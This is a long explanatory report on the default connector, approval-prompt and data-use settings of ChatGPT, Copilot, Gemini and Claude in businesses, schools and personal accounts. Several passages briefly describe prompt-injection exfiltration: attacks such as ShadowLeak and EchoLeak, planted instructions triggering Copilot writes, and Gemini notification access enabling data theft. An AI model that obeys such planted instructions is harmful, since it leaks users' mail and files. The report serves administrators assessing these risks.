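Microsoft, by contrast, turned on federated connectors by default after a seven-day review window. These connectors let Copilot fetch information live from an outside service when a user asks a question, instead of copying the service's data into Microsoft's search index beforehand. Unless an administrator changes the default, it also applies to connectors Microsoft adds later. Employees still have to sign in to the outside service, so the default makes connectors available but does not connect them to employees' accounts.

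In October 2026 Microsoft moved to a setting called "Allowed agent types" for this control. The name suggests that administrators choose among broad classes of agent, but it doesn't show whether connectors switched off before the move stayed off. A company that opted out before October should check that its connectors are still off.

Gemini's access to Google's own Workspace apps was off by default in 2024, and Google turned it on by default in April 2025. This first-party access requires no separate sign-in, so the new default can expose the mail of everyone who has Gemini.

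The Google console's setting for third-party apps determines whether outside assistants can read Google data, and by default it lets workplace users sign in to any such app. The April 2025 default does not determine this, or whether Gemini can reach services that other companies run. A company that wants to keep Gemini out of Gmail and ChatGPT out of Drive has to change two settings, and it cannot tell from either one what Gemini can do with an outside service such as Slack.

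### Which changes the assistant can make

OpenAI added write actions to its Google and Microsoft connectors on 13 March 2026 and left them off by default on Enterprise and Business plans. The actions let ChatGPT draft emails in Outlook, create documents and spreadsheets in Google's apps, and set up meetings. An administrator had to enable them separately for each app. Two days earlier, OpenAI had widened the permission scopes that its Microsoft connectors requested, and it told administrators that approving the scopes would not turn on any new actions.

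On 25 March, twelve days after the announcement that write actions would stay off for both plans, OpenAI combined its separate connectors for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into the Google Drive connector. The new Drive actions were off by default for Enterprise but on for Business, according to *ChatGPT Business* (2026), OpenAI's release notes for that plan. The 25 March entry does not separate reading from writing, but the earlier Docs and Sheets actions could create documents and spreadsheets. It is therefore safer for a Business owner to assume that ChatGPT can edit Google files until the list of actions shows otherwise.

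On 27 March OpenAI released new versions of its Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox connectors, with write actions where the service supported them. The connectors were off by default in Enterprise. In Business, OpenAI enabled them automatically and invited administrators to review the actions afterwards. OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether this also enabled every write action or whether administrators still had to enable some themselves.

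Summarising a plan as "write actions off" is risky because OpenAI set the default separately for each release. A Business customer who read only the 13 March notice would have had out-of-date information by the end of the month. Enterprise defaults are also hard to summarise because of the new starting set. The current help page still lists the combined Google Drive actions as off until an administrator enables them. If Drive is in the set, a new workspace might have the connector on with those actions off, but OpenAI does not explain how the two rules interact.

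Custom connectors, which a company adds itself, have a stricter rule. Since November 2025, when an administrator refreshes one to pick up its developer's changes, new actions have stayed off until someone approves them. But an action that the developer has modified keeps its earlier setting. If "send message" was on before the update, it stays on afterwards, even if the developer has changed what it sends. The rule can therefore miss a change like the one in the Postmark connector, where an existing function began copying emails to an outside address.

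Microsoft added write actions to Copilot's federated connectors in late 2026. Much of the protection for these actions comes from a prompt to the user.

### Who can turn off the prompt

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI replaced its "Action consent" control with app permissions. The default, then named "Important actions", let ChatGPT read from connected apps automatically but required it to ask before taking an action that could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. OpenAI has since renamed the options, and the default is now "Allow low-risk actions".

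From June, ChatGPT's documented default was to read from connected apps without a prompt, and an administrator who wanted a prompt for every search had to choose "Always ask". OpenAI did not state in its announcement how the earlier "Action consent" setting handled reading, so the change may have loosened the default or kept much the same behaviour under a new name.

That matters for attacks like the two on ChatGPT described earlier, which needed no write action. Under the June default, a user whose assistant searched Drive for passwords would see no approval prompt. A prompt would give the user a chance to notice that the search was odd and stop it, though they might not notice.

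Members of a ChatGPT workspace have limited power to relax these prompts. People with personal accounts may be offered "Always allow", which lets supported actions run without further prompts, but OpenAI does not offer this as a lasting permission to members of managed workspaces. Those members may be able to allow future low-risk actions on the same account, though a saved approval cannot override the workspace's restrictions. The standard workspace-wide menu also omits "Allow all actions", so an administrator who wants that option has to set it for individual apps that support it.

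Copilot's prompt for write actions gives employees more control, because they can dismiss it permanently. Someone who uses Copilot to update a project tracker twenty times a day would save twenty clicks by doing so, which may be sensible on an ordinary day. But the prompt would also no longer appear if a planted instruction caused Copilot to attempt an update. An administrator who knows that Copilot prompts before writing by default could wrongly assume that this employee still sees the prompt.

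Some ChatGPT features have their own approval prompts. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that reads and sends text messages through Apple's Messages app on a Mac. By default, the user must approve the message and its recipients before the plugin sends it. Administrators of managed workspaces can disable the plugin with the existing setting that controls whether ChatGPT can operate a computer.

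### Features that turn on unless an administrator objects

A review window gives an administrator time to refuse a new feature before it starts. The feature is usually off during the window. After the window ends, it is on unless the administrator has refused it.

OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT Work, an agent that researches on the web and carries out long tasks across connected apps and files. On 9 July 2026, it gave Enterprise workspaces a two-week preview of the web and mobile versions. Work stayed off during the preview, and administrators could opt out before it turned on. On 23 July, OpenAI's release notes described it as on for members unless an owner or administrator had turned it off.

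Work does not make any new connector available, so if a company has Google Drive off, its employees can't use Drive through Work. Work does affect people who have already linked their accounts, because an agent that can take many more steps per request now uses their existing connections. Someone who linked Drive in April to find documents may, by August, have an assistant that can combine those documents with web research and repeat the task every Monday, and nobody is required to ask that person to reconsider the original sign-in.

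The same is true of memory. On 25 June OpenAI announced an improved version that draws on past chats, with about two weeks of early access for Enterprise before it turned on by default. OpenAI says that, with memory on, ChatGPT may remember information it has read from an app, unless the app or source forbids this. It says ChatGPT may also use information from apps to write web search queries. In a workspace with connected mailboxes, memory affects how long the contents of an email can influence the assistant. An administrator who thinks of memory as a convenience, like remembering that somebody prefers short answers, might overlook this.

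Other features have followed a similar timetable of about two weeks. OpenAI made a new voice mode optional on 23 July and the default in early August for workspaces with voice enabled. On 17 September it announced that ChatGPT for Word would be on by default from 1 October, although a Microsoft 365 administrator also had to allow the add-in. This interval is not guaranteed, however. When OpenAI brought its GPT-6 model to Enterprise chat in October, it said there would be no new preview period for administrators.

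The protection a window gives depends on whether anyone looks during it. Suppose the window could open on any day, and an administrator reviews settings every thirty days without reading the supplier's notices in between. A review would fall inside a fourteen-day window about 47% of the time and inside a seven-day window about 23% of the time. With a review every thirteen weeks, the figures drop to about 15% and 8%. An administrator who reads every notice as it arrives would catch every window, but a week's holiday can last as long as Microsoft's entire window.

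OpenAI has used windows for features of ChatGPT itself, while new connectors in ChatGPT Enterprise generally stay off until someone turns them on. Microsoft's default, by contrast, applies to connectors, including ones that do not yet exist when the administrator first decides. An administrator who leaves the setting alone because nothing on the current list looks alarming has also accepted future services that nobody could have assessed.

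OpenAI has kept several features off until an administrator acts:

- Tasks that start when an event occurs, such as the arrival of a Gmail message, began off for Enterprise in August 2026.
- Websites that members build with ChatGPT can read visitors' connected accounts only if an administrator allows it for each plugin, under a setting that began off in September.
- Computer History, which records what an employee does in selected programs on a Mac, needs both an administrator's permission and the employee's agreement.

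Event-triggered tasks would otherwise have been especially exposed to prompt injection. An employee normally has to ask a question before ChatGPT reads a stranger's email, but here the email itself starts the assistant. The task still works only within the account's permissions and pauses if an action needs approval.

OpenAI can also reverse an "off" default within weeks, which can make a customer's security policy outdated. On 21 May 2026 it let employees share plugins they had built, but sharing was off for Enterprise customers unless they contacted OpenAI. By 5 June sharing was on by default for eligible Enterprise workspaces, and administrators had to edit a configuration to disable it.

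### The office suite sets a default too

Even if a connector is on in ChatGPT, the company that holds the data can require an administrator's approval. Microsoft and Google have opposite defaults for this, and the difference can matter more than the choice of ChatGPT plan.

In a Microsoft tenant, Entra settings determine whether employees can give an outside app access themselves or have to ask an administrator. In the summer of 2025, Microsoft changed the consent policy it manages for customers so that employees can no longer let an outside app read all the files and SharePoint sites they can open. They can still approve lesser permissions, such as letting an app see their name and email address. The policy doesn't apply to tenants that have chosen their own consent rules, so a company that deliberately allowed user consent years ago may still allow it.

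Suppose a small design studio buys ChatGPT Business and leaves every setting unchanged. If the studio uses Google Drive, the connector is on in ChatGPT and Google's default lets an employee sign in and grant the scopes, so the employee can connect the studio's files without an administrator having made any decision about it. If the studio uses SharePoint and has Microsoft's managed policy, the ChatGPT plan and defaults are the same, but the employee can't connect the files without administrator approval.

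At a large company with an older ChatGPT Enterprise workspace, the connector is off by default in ChatGPT, so employees can't use it in that workspace whichever office suite they have. If a new workspace's starting set includes the connector, ChatGPT no longer blocks it by default. A Microsoft customer would still have Entra's policy, while a Google customer would rely on a console setting that allows access unless somebody has changed it.

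Entra's default protects data in Microsoft's services from outside apps. It doesn't restrict Copilot, which can reach the same files because it is a Microsoft product. It also doesn't cover data that Copilot fetches from another company's service through a federated connector, where that company's sign-in and consent rules apply. A tenant's settings can therefore tightly limit what ChatGPT reads from SharePoint while placing few limits on what Copilot reads from other services.

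An administrator who approves ChatGPT in Entra may grant permissions for actions that employees cannot use yet. OpenAI shows the administrator each Microsoft permission with the ChatGPT actions that depend on it, and labels the unavailable ones "Upcoming" so that they can be reviewed in advance. One request can also cover several Microsoft connectors. The approval does not turn on any action in ChatGPT or connect any employee's account. But if the ChatGPT administrator has also chosen to enable all new actions, an upcoming action could later start working without a further decision from either administrator. Leaving the optional permissions out of the request, or setting new actions to stay off, would prevent this.

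### Why smaller firms start with more switched on

OpenAI has repeatedly set a more open default for Business customers and a closed one for Enterprise customers on the same day. On 22 April 2026, it launched workspace agents, which were on by default for Business and off for Enterprise. On 2 June, it launched Sites, its tool for building internal websites, with the same defaults. Its March changes to Google Drive, Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox followed this pattern.

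OpenAI does not explain the difference in its announcements. The closest it comes is saying that the settings for future actions are meant "to reduce administrative overhead" for teams that want connectors to stay current. This explains why a customer might like automatic additions, but not why OpenAI chose them for small customers rather than large ones.

One plausible explanation is that many small firms have nobody to review connectors. OpenAI's Enterprise quickstart is written for customers that have an identity system, named owners and administrators, user groups, and rules on security and record-keeping. A firm of twelve people may have only the person who bought the subscription, who has other work to do. If every connector were off by default, that person might never find the setting to turn them on, and the staff would conclude that ChatGPT couldn't read their files. OpenAI also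 has a commercial interest in customers using what they have paid for. The published defaults fit both explanations, so they can't show which is right.

Large customers may also have more power to insist on stricter defaults. A bank's security department can refuse to buy a product that connects to mailboxes before the bank has approved it, whereas a small firm usually accepts the product as sold. This explanation is also an inference, and it fits less well with the new starting set for Enterprise, which moves OpenAI's largest customers some way towards the Business default. OpenAI may have found that too many of them left useful connectors off, or its newer controls may have made it more confident. It has published no figures that would settle this.

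Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans differ in the same direction, but by much less. Owners have to add connectors on both plans, and Team's default is more open only in letting members request them. Small customers can therefore find out which connectors their staff want without granting access in advance, though someone has to answer the requests.

The open default is also harder to restrict on ChatGPT Business, which lacks the role-based controls and connection records available to Enterprise customers. Allowing Google Drive for one designer means allowing everyone in the workspace to connect it.

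In a firm of twelve, one person often has access to nearly everything, including the payroll, the contracts and the shared mailbox. That person is likely to be the owner who bought the subscription, who is also the member most likely to try the connectors first. A small firm may hold less data than a bank, though, and it has fewer employees who might connect an account carelessly.

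## What are the defaults in schools and universities?

ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's education plan, shares nearly all of its connector defaults with ChatGPT Enterprise. Google's education editions differ more from its workplace ones because several of their defaults depend on whether the user is under 18. Gemini can read an adult's school email and files by default. A pupil under 18 can't link a school Google account to an outside app such as ChatGPT until the school decides whether to allow that app.

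The workplace defaults for Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot may not apply to education customers, so a school that uses either should check the defaults in its own console.

| Setting | Product and users | Starting state | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | ChatGPT Edu, older workspaces | Off | December 2025 |
| Availability | ChatGPT Edu, new workspaces | A selected set on, later apps generally off | Current help page |
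| Google Drive actions | ChatGPT Edu | Off | Since 25 March 2026 |
| Plugin sharing | ChatGPT Edu | On | 21 May 2026 |
| Gemini's access to Gmail, Drive and other Workspace apps | Google's education editions, users 18 and over | On | Since April 2025 |
| Gemini's access to Google Classroom | Google's education editions, users 18 and over | On | June 2026 |
| Sign-in to outside apps with a school Google account | Users under 18 | Blocked until the school reviews the app | Announced August 2023 |

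### Where ChatGPT Edu differs from Enterprise

The clearest difference in defaults between Edu and Enterprise lasted about two weeks. OpenAI turned on plugin sharing for Edu when it introduced the feature on 21 May 2026, but didn't turn it on for Enterprise until 5 June. It gave no reason for the difference. Sharing a plugin does not give access to anyone's files, but on a campus with thousands of members, the plugin's instructions may come from a stranger.

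Edu also has a data export feature, which OpenAI released in June 2026 and left off by default. It lets members download their conversations and upload them to a personal ChatGPT account, which is useful to graduating students. The setting applies to the whole workspace, so turning it on also lets staff export their conversations, which may contain material that ChatGPT fetched from university files.

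Universities may have fewer ways to limit access once a connector is on. OpenAI offers its content restrictions for Google Drive, Teams and Outlook in Enterprise workspaces, and its help page describes the block on linking work accounts to outside workspaces as an Enterprise option. An Edu administrator who wants either control should first ask OpenAI whether it is available in their workspace.

Review windows can also fit badly with the academic year. Edu had the same two-week preview of ChatGPT Work as Enterprise, from 9 to 23 July, when many universities in the northern hemisphere are on summer break and administrators may be away.

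### OpenAI's advice to campuses and to school districts

In December 2025, OpenAI advised universities to turn connectors on. In its guidance on role-based access control, *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025), OpenAI wrote that there did not appear to be "any significant risk associated with read-only access". Most connectors could only read at the time. OpenAI added that each person still had to sign in to the outside service and that the university could refuse access from its own systems. For example, a university could make the Outlook connector available to everybody in ChatGPT and use a rule in its Microsoft tenant to decide which groups could connect a university inbox. Students could still connect their private Outlook inboxes.

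The points about sign-in and the university's own controls are sound, but the claim about read-only access is weak. The two 2025 attacks on ChatGPT described earlier stole data without any write action in the connected app. The same guidance recommended giving students, staff and faculty access to Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited. OpenAI had fixed that flaw by then, but the risky combination of connected mail and web browsing remained. OpenAI has since added write actions, although they are off by default in Edu.

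In the guidance, OpenAI also told campuses that a connector had to be on for everyone or for no one. OpenAI had announced role-based control of connectors in its release notes on 28 August 2025, so this advice was probably out of date when OpenAI published it. A university that relied on it might have turned on the Outlook connector for 30,000 students when it could have started with one office.

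OpenAI's later advice to school districts is more careful. *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 29 May 2026) tells administrators to check, among other things, who should see an app, whether it can take actions, and whether the source holds sensitive district information before they enable it. OpenAI suggests limiting sensitive operational systems to specific approved roles, keeping pilot apps to a test group, and turning off individual actions that nobody needs. For instance, a district could disable the listing of recent files and leave search on.

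This advice warns districts against syncing highly sensitive sources, which meant letting ChatGPT index their contents in advance. That part is obsolete because OpenAI had retired sync by mid-October 2026. The rest of the advice takes write actions into account, so it would serve a university better than the December document does.

### What Gemini can read, and for whom

In April 2025, Google turned on Gemini's access to Gmail, Drive and its other Workspace apps. The change included the education editions, but only for users aged 18 and over (Google, 2025). In June, Google opened the Gemini app to education users of all ages (Google, 2025). Under these two rules, a 14-year-old can use the app but can't have it search a school inbox.

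Google's current instructions for the administrator's switch do not repeat the age condition. Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* has a table of features by age, last updated on 19 December 2025, which covers the connection to Workspace apps. A school that relies on the restriction should check that table and then test the feature from a pupil's account.

Google relies on age labels that administrators set for this purpose and does not work out users' ages itself. It treats unlabelled users as under 18 in primary and secondary schools and as adults in higher education, where it requires administrators to identify anyone under 18.

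Mistakes are more likely to be noticed under the school default than under the university one. An unlabelled teacher loses features and will probably complain, and somebody then fixes the label. An unlabelled 17-year-old at a university gets adult access and may have no reason to report it.

The age condition also applies to the person using Gemini, not the people in the data. In June 2026 Google connected Gemini to Classroom, its service for setting and collecting schoolwork. According to Google's *Make Gemini more helpful and relevant to your teaching goals* (2026), the connection is on by default in all education domains and off everywhere else, and only adults can use it. A teacher can ask Gemini which pupils have handed in their work, how they did on earlier assignments and who needs help. Gemini can therefore read information about 12-year-olds through their teachers' accounts by default.

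Through this connection, Gemini can draft an assignment or announcement but can't post one directly, delete one or enter grades. At launch the connection did not support data regions, so Google might store usage data outside the region a school had chosen. Google expected to add that support later in 2026. Until then, a school that has promised parents to keep data in a particular region has a reason to turn the connection off. It can do so for everyone or for selected groups, and individual teachers can turn it off for themselves.

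Gemini in Classroom, a separate feature that puts Gemini's tools inside Classroom and gives pupils study help based on their assignments, has a different age rule from the Classroom app in Gemini. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* lists the feature as on by default for users of all ages. Turning off the Classroom app in Gemini does not turn off Gemini in Classroom.

An administrator who turns off Gemini's conversation history also cuts off its access to Workspace apps, including mail and files. History is on by default and Google keeps it for 18 months, so an administrator might turn it off to protect privacy without realizing that Gemini will no longer be able to find documents.

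### Which outside apps pupils can sign in to

Google's default lets adults sign in to any third-party app but blocks education users under 18 from doing so. Google (2023) announced the under-18 rule that August and gave administrators until 23 October to review the apps their pupils already used. Pupils would lose access to any app that had not been reviewed by then.

According to Google's *Manage access to unconfigured third-party apps for users designated as under 18*, Google blocks pupils from linking a school account to an app that the school has not reviewed, and usually offers a button to request access. A teacher can also make the request for a pupil. The administrator then sees how many people have asked for the app and which Google data it has previously requested, and can approve or block it for particular groups. If the administrator ignores the request for six months, the app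 drops off the list of requested apps and pupils still can't use it.

An app that the administrator marks as trusted can request any of the pupil's Google data, including the contents of Drive, which may be far more than the pupil asked for. The safest way to approve an AI assistant is to allow only named scopes.

Google's *Manage Marketplace apps access for users designated as under 18* says that add-ons from the Workspace app store are also blocked from pupils' Google data unless the school has allowed, installed or configured them.

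In *Google Third Party Apps*, the American school district Northbridge Public Schools tells families and staff how it handles the rule. The district has allowed most of the learning resources on its approved list in advance. Any other app that needs a student's school login produces an error message, so the district reviews an app before a child can connect it.

The rule for users under 18 causes problems at universities, where most people in a class may be exempt. Michigan Tech's *Google Workspace restrictions for minors* warns that the block also covers Outlook, Thunderbird and Apple's mail program, so a 17-year-old first-year student can't read university email in them. The university applies the same restrictions to employees under 18.

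Both policies cover outside apps in general, so they show what happens to an AI connector that nobody has reviewed, but not which connectors either institution would approve. The block protects only the school's Google data. The school can't use its Google console to stop a pupil from linking a ChatGPT account to a private Dropbox.

### What the law asks of a starting setting

Under FERPA, the US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, schools and universities that receive Department of Education funding generally need written consent before disclosing personal information from a student's education records. A parent gives that consent until the student turns 18 or enters higher education, after which the student gives it. A 17-year-old undergraduate can therefore have an adult's rights under FERPA while Google applies its restrictions for children.

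Under FERPA, a school can share student records without consent if the company receiving them does work the school would otherwise give its own staff, and if the school keeps direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records. FERPA doesn't require connectors to start on or off. The school has to decide whether each company meets the conditions, so an agreement with OpenAI doesn't establish that Notion or Dropbox meets them. Leaving connectors off by default gives the school time to decide before a staff member sends student records through one.

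The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) places its main duties on companies. A company that aims a service at children under 13, or knows that it is collecting their data, must first get a parent's verifiable consent. It must also let the parent agree to the collection but refuse disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. This comes close to a rule about defaults, because a parent's consent to an assistant doesn't automatically extend to every app the assistant can reach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf when the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes.

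COPPA does not cover pupils aged 13 to 17, so Google's age limit of 18 is stricter than that law requires. Google's terms make schools responsible for obtaining any parental consent needed for outside apps. An administrator who approves an app for pupils must click to confirm a notice about this consent, but the click does not prove that any parent has agreed.

The UK Children's Code, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Settings must be "high privacy" by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default, taking the child's best interests into account. The natural reading is that a connector should stay off until someone deliberately turns it on.

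The code does not bind schools, though, and it generally doesn't apply to a company that handles pupils' data only on a school's instructions. It can apply if the company has a say in why and how it uses the data. A British school that buys an assistant under its own contract may therefore be largely responsible for choosing the default, under general data protection law.

### One campus with three groups

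Suppose a university has one new ChatGPT Edu workspace and keeps its files in Google Drive. The workspace's members are staff with confidential research data, adult students, and some 17-year-olds taking courses early. The university's agreement with OpenAI allows all of them to use ChatGPT.

If nobody changes the default settings, the three groups get the same access. Google treats the 17-year-olds as adults because nobody has labelled them as under 18. If Google Drive is among the apps OpenAI turns on by default, anyone on campus can connect a university account to it, including researchers with confidential files.

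The administrators could separate the groups like this:

| Group | In ChatGPT | In Google's console |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with research data | Drive connector off | Let ChatGPT use the sign-in scope only, and turn off Gemini's access to Workspace apps |
| Adult students | Drive connector on, write actions off | Let ChatGPT use named reading scopes |
| Students under 18 | All connectors off | Label them as under 18 and leave ChatGPT unapproved for them |

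Google's setting matters more than ChatGPT's for the researchers because it also stops them from linking university files to a personal ChatGPT account. If staff log in to ChatGPT with their Google accounts, marking it as "Blocked" would stop them from logging in. Allowing only the sign-in scope avoids this. The 17-year-olds could also be unable to log in, unless the university lets users under 18 sign in to apps that request only a name, email address and profile picture.

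The administrators also have to approve ChatGPT only for the adult students' group. If they approve it for the whole university, it no longer counts as an unreviewed app, and the 17-year-olds are no longer blocked from it.

Roles in ChatGPT can undo this separation. When a member has several roles, OpenAI combines their permissions, and a role that allows something overrides one that denies it. A 17-year-old in both the under-18 group and the library staff group would get whatever connectors the library staff have. A doctoral student who also teaches could get the Drive connector through the student role even though the research role has it turned off. The university needs groups that don't overlap, or a separate workspace for the 17-year-olds, and should test the result with an account that belongs to two groups.

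It should also label the 17-year-olds as under 18 before term starts. When an administrator changes someone from adult to under 18, that person loses access to some Google services, and after 30 days Google begins deleting the data they created there.

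## What are the defaults for personal accounts?

A personal account has no administrator to restrict connectors or block scopes. If Alice pays for ChatGPT herself and links it to a private Gmail address, the main control on both the ChatGPT and Google sides is her own decision to sign in to an app. After that, the supplier's defaults determine what the assistant does without asking her and what happens to the data it reads.

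ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's consumer Copilot (not the Microsoft 365 Copilot sold to companies) generally can't open a user's mail or files in another service until the user connects the account. Defaults vary more for the suppliers' own services. Consumer Copilot needs permission even for Microsoft's Outlook.com, but Gemini can send messages from an Android phone without the user connecting a messaging app.

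| Setting | Product | Starting state | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to mail and files | ChatGPT and Claude | None until the user signs in | December 2026 |
| Connection to mail and files | Consumer Copilot, including Outlook.com and OneDrive | None until the user connects each service | July 2026 |
| Personal Intelligence | Gemini, with Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search | Off | Since January 2026 |
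| WhatsApp calls and messages | Gemini on Android | On, if the phone's permissions allow it | November 2026 |
| Smart features | Gmail and other Workspace apps | Off in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK, generally on elsewhere | August 2026 |
| Use of Bing, MSN and Edge data | Consumer Copilot | On | February 2026 |
| Approval prompts | ChatGPT | Low-risk actions run without asking | December 2026 |
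| Approval prompts | Claude, sending Gmail or sharing, moving and trashing Drive files | Asks first | August 2026 |

### What ChatGPT does without asking

ChatGPT's default permission on personal accounts is "Allow low-risk actions", the same as in workspaces. Alice can change it for her whole account or, according to OpenAI, for a single connected account. If she has linked two mailboxes, she can have ChatGPT ask before every search of her main one and keep the default for the one that receives newsletters.

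A user with a personal account can loosen an app's permission without opening the settings, because an approval prompt may include "Always allow". Someone who chose "Always ask" in the settings could therefore undo that choice for a mailbox with one click while trying to send an email.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for financial trades. Some plugins let adults with US accounts place trades through an outside provider, but the user must confirm each trade separately on a screen the provider controls, even if they have a saved permission.

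Apple's iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar don't use OAuth. To connect them, Alice creates an app-specific password in her Apple account and gives it to ChatGPT. She sees no page of scopes to read or refuse, so she depends more on the limits OpenAI built into the plugin. She can later cancel the app-specific password in her Apple account without changing her main password.

### Memory and model training

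When memory is on, ChatGPT may share what it remembers with an app, and may also remember what it reads there. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the design service Canva for a flyer. Canva may receive relevant memories, such as that the user has a dog-walking business, along with context from the conversation and the user's approximate location. In principle, ChatGPT could learn a detail from Alice's email in March and share it with a different company in June.

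According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, after a user disconnects the mailbox, any of its data already in chats, saved files and memories remains until the user deletes those separately. Turning memory off leaves the mailbox connected. ChatGPT can also use connected data to suggest prompts before the user asks for anything, and a separate setting controls this feature.

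On the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI may train its models on information from connected apps if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Personal accounts have generally started with it on, so users who object may want to check it before connecting anything.

OpenAI makes an exception for connected Google apps and doesn't train its general models directly on their data, even with the setting on. It may still train on Google data that the user pastes or uploads, on conversations that the user submits as feedback, and on anything that appears in ChatGPT's response. For example, if Alice asks for a summary of a hospital letter in her Gmail, OpenAI may train on the summary, though not directly on the letter. Turning the setting off excludes app data from training, even where it appears in the conversation.

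Google makes almost the same distinction for Gemini. It does not train directly on a Gmail inbox, but it does train on "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" from a user's email and files, in Google's words as quoted by PC Gamer. A company can therefore truthfully promise not to train on someone's inbox and still train on an accurate summary of it.

Anthropic may use connector content to improve its models if a consumer has opted in to training, according to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026. Microsoft promises not to use data from connected services to train Copilot, which is the broadest promise of the four.

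### Claude and consumer Copilot

Claude users on personal plans choose a connector from a directory and sign in to the service. They can then switch the connector on or off for a particular conversation. According to Anthropic, Claude can bring a connected app into a conversation without being told to, so the switch is not an approval prompt.

Until recently, the main protection was that Claude could do little with a connected account. In May 2026, Anthropic still described most of its own connectors for Google, Microsoft and Slack as read-only. By August, Claude could send, reply to and forward Gmail messages for paying users. By default, Claude asks for approval before each of these actions, according to Anthropic's support page, as quoted by 9to5Google. The same default applies when Claude shares, moves or trashes files in Google Drive, according to support text reproduced in Tom's Guide's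 *Claude can now send Gmail emails*.

Claude's default is easier for a user to predict than ChatGPT's because Anthropic names the actions that need approval, while OpenAI has ChatGPT assess the risk of each action. Both assistants will probably ask before emailing a user's landlord, but either may search the user's mail without asking.

Users of consumer Copilot have to connect OneDrive and Outlook.com, just as they do Gmail and Google Drive. If they ask about tomorrow's calendar before connecting one, Copilot prompts them for permission to connect. When the connectors reached test versions of Copilot for Windows in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) described them as opt-in. An attack like EchoLeak, which exploited Microsoft 365 Copilot's automatic access to company mail, would have no mailbox to read in a consumer account whose owner had never connected one.

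Copilot does start with access to some other personal data. Windows Latest's *Microsoft Copilot Usage Data* (2026) reported in February that a setting in the memory menu, on by default, let Copilot draw on the user's activity in Bing, MSN, Edge and other Microsoft products. Microsoft confirms that this data personalises Copilot's answers and explains how to turn the setting off. Microsoft says a newer toggle, "One shared experience", also lets Copilot chats affect other products, so a chat about a holiday can change what the user sees on Bing and MSN.

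Web searches reveal less than a full mailbox, but they can still show that someone is ill or looking for another job. Under this default, Copilot has information about users beyond their chats even when they have connected nothing, though they may reasonably believe it doesn't.

### Gemini and Personal Intelligence

Google has changed its approach to Gemini's access to personal data at least once. In May 2024, most Gemini extensions, now called connectors, were on by default for personal accounts. Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini combine information from Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, was off by default when Google launched it as a US beta on 14 January 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*).

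Google said that at launch it also disconnected Gmail or Photos for people who had already linked them to Gemini, so they had to choose again. The reset is inconvenient, but it means that someone who agreed to let Gemini find an email has not also agreed to let it draw conclusions from years of photos and searches.

The opt-in card lets users choose which apps to connect or press "Connect all". Once someone has opted in, Personal Intelligence is on in every new chat unless they turn it off for that chat. Google tells people who want to remove a fact to delete the chat and disconnect the app, because the fact may remain in a saved chat and Gemini may retrieve it again from a connected app.

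Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature initially required a paid plan. In March, Google extended it to free users in the United States and kept it off by default, according to MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (2026). A supplier can still keep asking users to turn on a feature that is off by default, and accepting once changes the setting, even after several refusals. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* describes repeated requests to a columnist, who kept the feature off.

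Personal Intelligence did not make all of Gemini's connections opt-in. In June 2026, Google still described some connected apps as designed to work automatically. If a user types @ followed by the name of an unconnected app, Gemini either connects it or asks for permission first, depending on the app.

### Gemini's access to calls and messages on Android

The most disputed of these automatic connections are on Android phones. Until July 2025, turning off Gemini Apps Activity, the setting that saves prompts to a Google account, also disconnected Gemini from other apps. From 7 July, Google let Gemini use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities (which controls alarms and device settings) even with Activity off.

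Google told Android Authority that the change was good for users because they could now make calls, send messages and set timers without Google reviewing their chats or using them to improve its models. 9to5Google's *No, Gemini is not making a ‘concerning’ privacy change* agreed and argued that other outlets had misrepresented it. Laptop Mag's *Google Gemini is about to control your messages and calls* objected that the four connections were on by default, even for people who had disabled tracking, and that nobody had asked them first.

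These positions are compatible because, before July, one switch controlled both what Google saved and what Gemini could do. The July change gave useful functions to people who had turned the switch off to avoid having their prompts saved. But those who had turned it off to keep Gemini away from their messaging apps lost that protection unless they found a second set of switches. Google could have served both groups by separating the settings and leaving the four apps off for anyone who had turned Activity off.

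According to Google's page from November 2026, Gemini can use the WhatsApp connection to send messages and place calls, but not to read or summarise the message history. Some of the alarm was about Gemini reading that history. A separate connection, Device assistance, lets Gemini read and reply to notifications, including those from WhatsApp. Disconnecting WhatsApp leaves that access in place, so a user who wants to stop Gemini from reading incoming messages has to disconnect Device assistance too.

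With both connections on, Gemini can read text from anyone who can message the phone, and it can send messages. Notifications often contain private information, such as one-time login codes. Together, these three conditions make data theft possible even if the user hasn't linked any outside accounts, although Google's other defences may still stop an attack.

### Gmail's smart features

Gmail has three settings for "smart features". The first covers features inside Gmail, Chat and Meet, such as suggested text. The second covers features that work across Workspace, including Gemini. The third lets other Google products, such as Maps and Wallet, use Workspace data, and it must be on before Personal Intelligence can connect to Gmail.

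Google says all three settings are off by default for people who live in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland or the UK. Its page for individuals doesn't give the default elsewhere, but the natural reading is that personal accounts there start with them on. For organisations, Google says smart features start off for domains in those regions and on everywhere else.

The regional rule may not hold for every account. Brinkmann (2025), in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, found the features turned on in one account, although Google said they were off by default in that region. One account isn't enough to tell how common this is, and an earlier choice by its owner could explain it. European users who care about the setting may still want to check it.

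### Did Google turn Gemini on in Gmail without consent?

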